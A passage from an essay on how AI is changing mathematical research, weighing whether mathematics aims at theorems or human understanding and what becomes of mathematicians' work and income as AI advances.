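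People therefore chose the question and made sense of the answer, while an AI did much of the work in between. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* likewise says that progress depends on researchers asking the right questions. That describes how the work is divided now, but choosing a fruitful question and explaining a proof are also cognitive tasks. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several of his calculations. An AI that was better than every mathematician would also be better at choosing questions and explaining proofs.

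### What mathematics is for

Whether mathematicians would still have a role depends on what their work is for. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) doubts that mathematicians agree on whether their goal is to discover new results or to help people understand mathematics. Tao argued at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that the field needs to start asking such questions about its goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

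If the goal of mathematics is to prove theorems, people are useful only until AI can choose questions as well as they can. But Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the product of mathematics was always human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were by-products. On that view, people are indispensable, because an AI might explain the counterexample better than Tao did but can't understand it for the reader.

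AI can produce more proofs without adding to human understanding of mathematics. *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, published by Math Scholar, describes AI proofs in which something obvious takes up pages and the hardest part gets only a few sentences. In September, Goldberg predicted in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that the results in a collection of manuscripts from OpenAI would turn out to be true, but wrote that it was still unclear whether the manuscripts contained proofs people could learn from. Goldberg sees AI as a threat to the human institutions for understanding mathematics. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh worries that mathematicians who rely on AI may lose the direct experience of understanding, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

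Human understanding still has some practical value because it can improve joint work by preventing an AI from solving the wrong problem. A proof-checking program can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. People who understand the subject can notice a mismatch. Similarly, a patient who understands a treatment they have to consent to, or an official who understands a policy they have to answer for, can notice if it addresses the wrong problem.

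Tao's explanation mainly benefited him and his readers, though, and didn't make the counterexample any more certain. People could keep benefiting in this way however far ahead AI got, but it isn't clear who would pay them to do so. Baker describes students and researchers without permanent posts as understandably "freaking out" about their future. Universities might keep employing mathematicians to teach if students preferred human teachers, which would make mathematics another nostalgic job.

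Mathematicians who could no longer earn a living from their work would need another income. Korinek and Juelfs argue that people who value the structure, purpose or meaning of work might reasonably carry on even if their market wage fell to zero. Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional income, so that nobody has to do a pointless job to earn it. They see a case for governments to encourage work only if it benefits others, for example by creating social connections, or if people underestimate how much good it does them. They suspect that society could eventually find better ways to provide those benefits.

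An income wouldn't replace everything people get from being needed. Restrepo writes that work used to give people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his model the loss would hardly be noticeable. A mathematician could still spend years understanding a proof and find it worthwhile, just as amateur players enjoy chess even though any phone could beat them.
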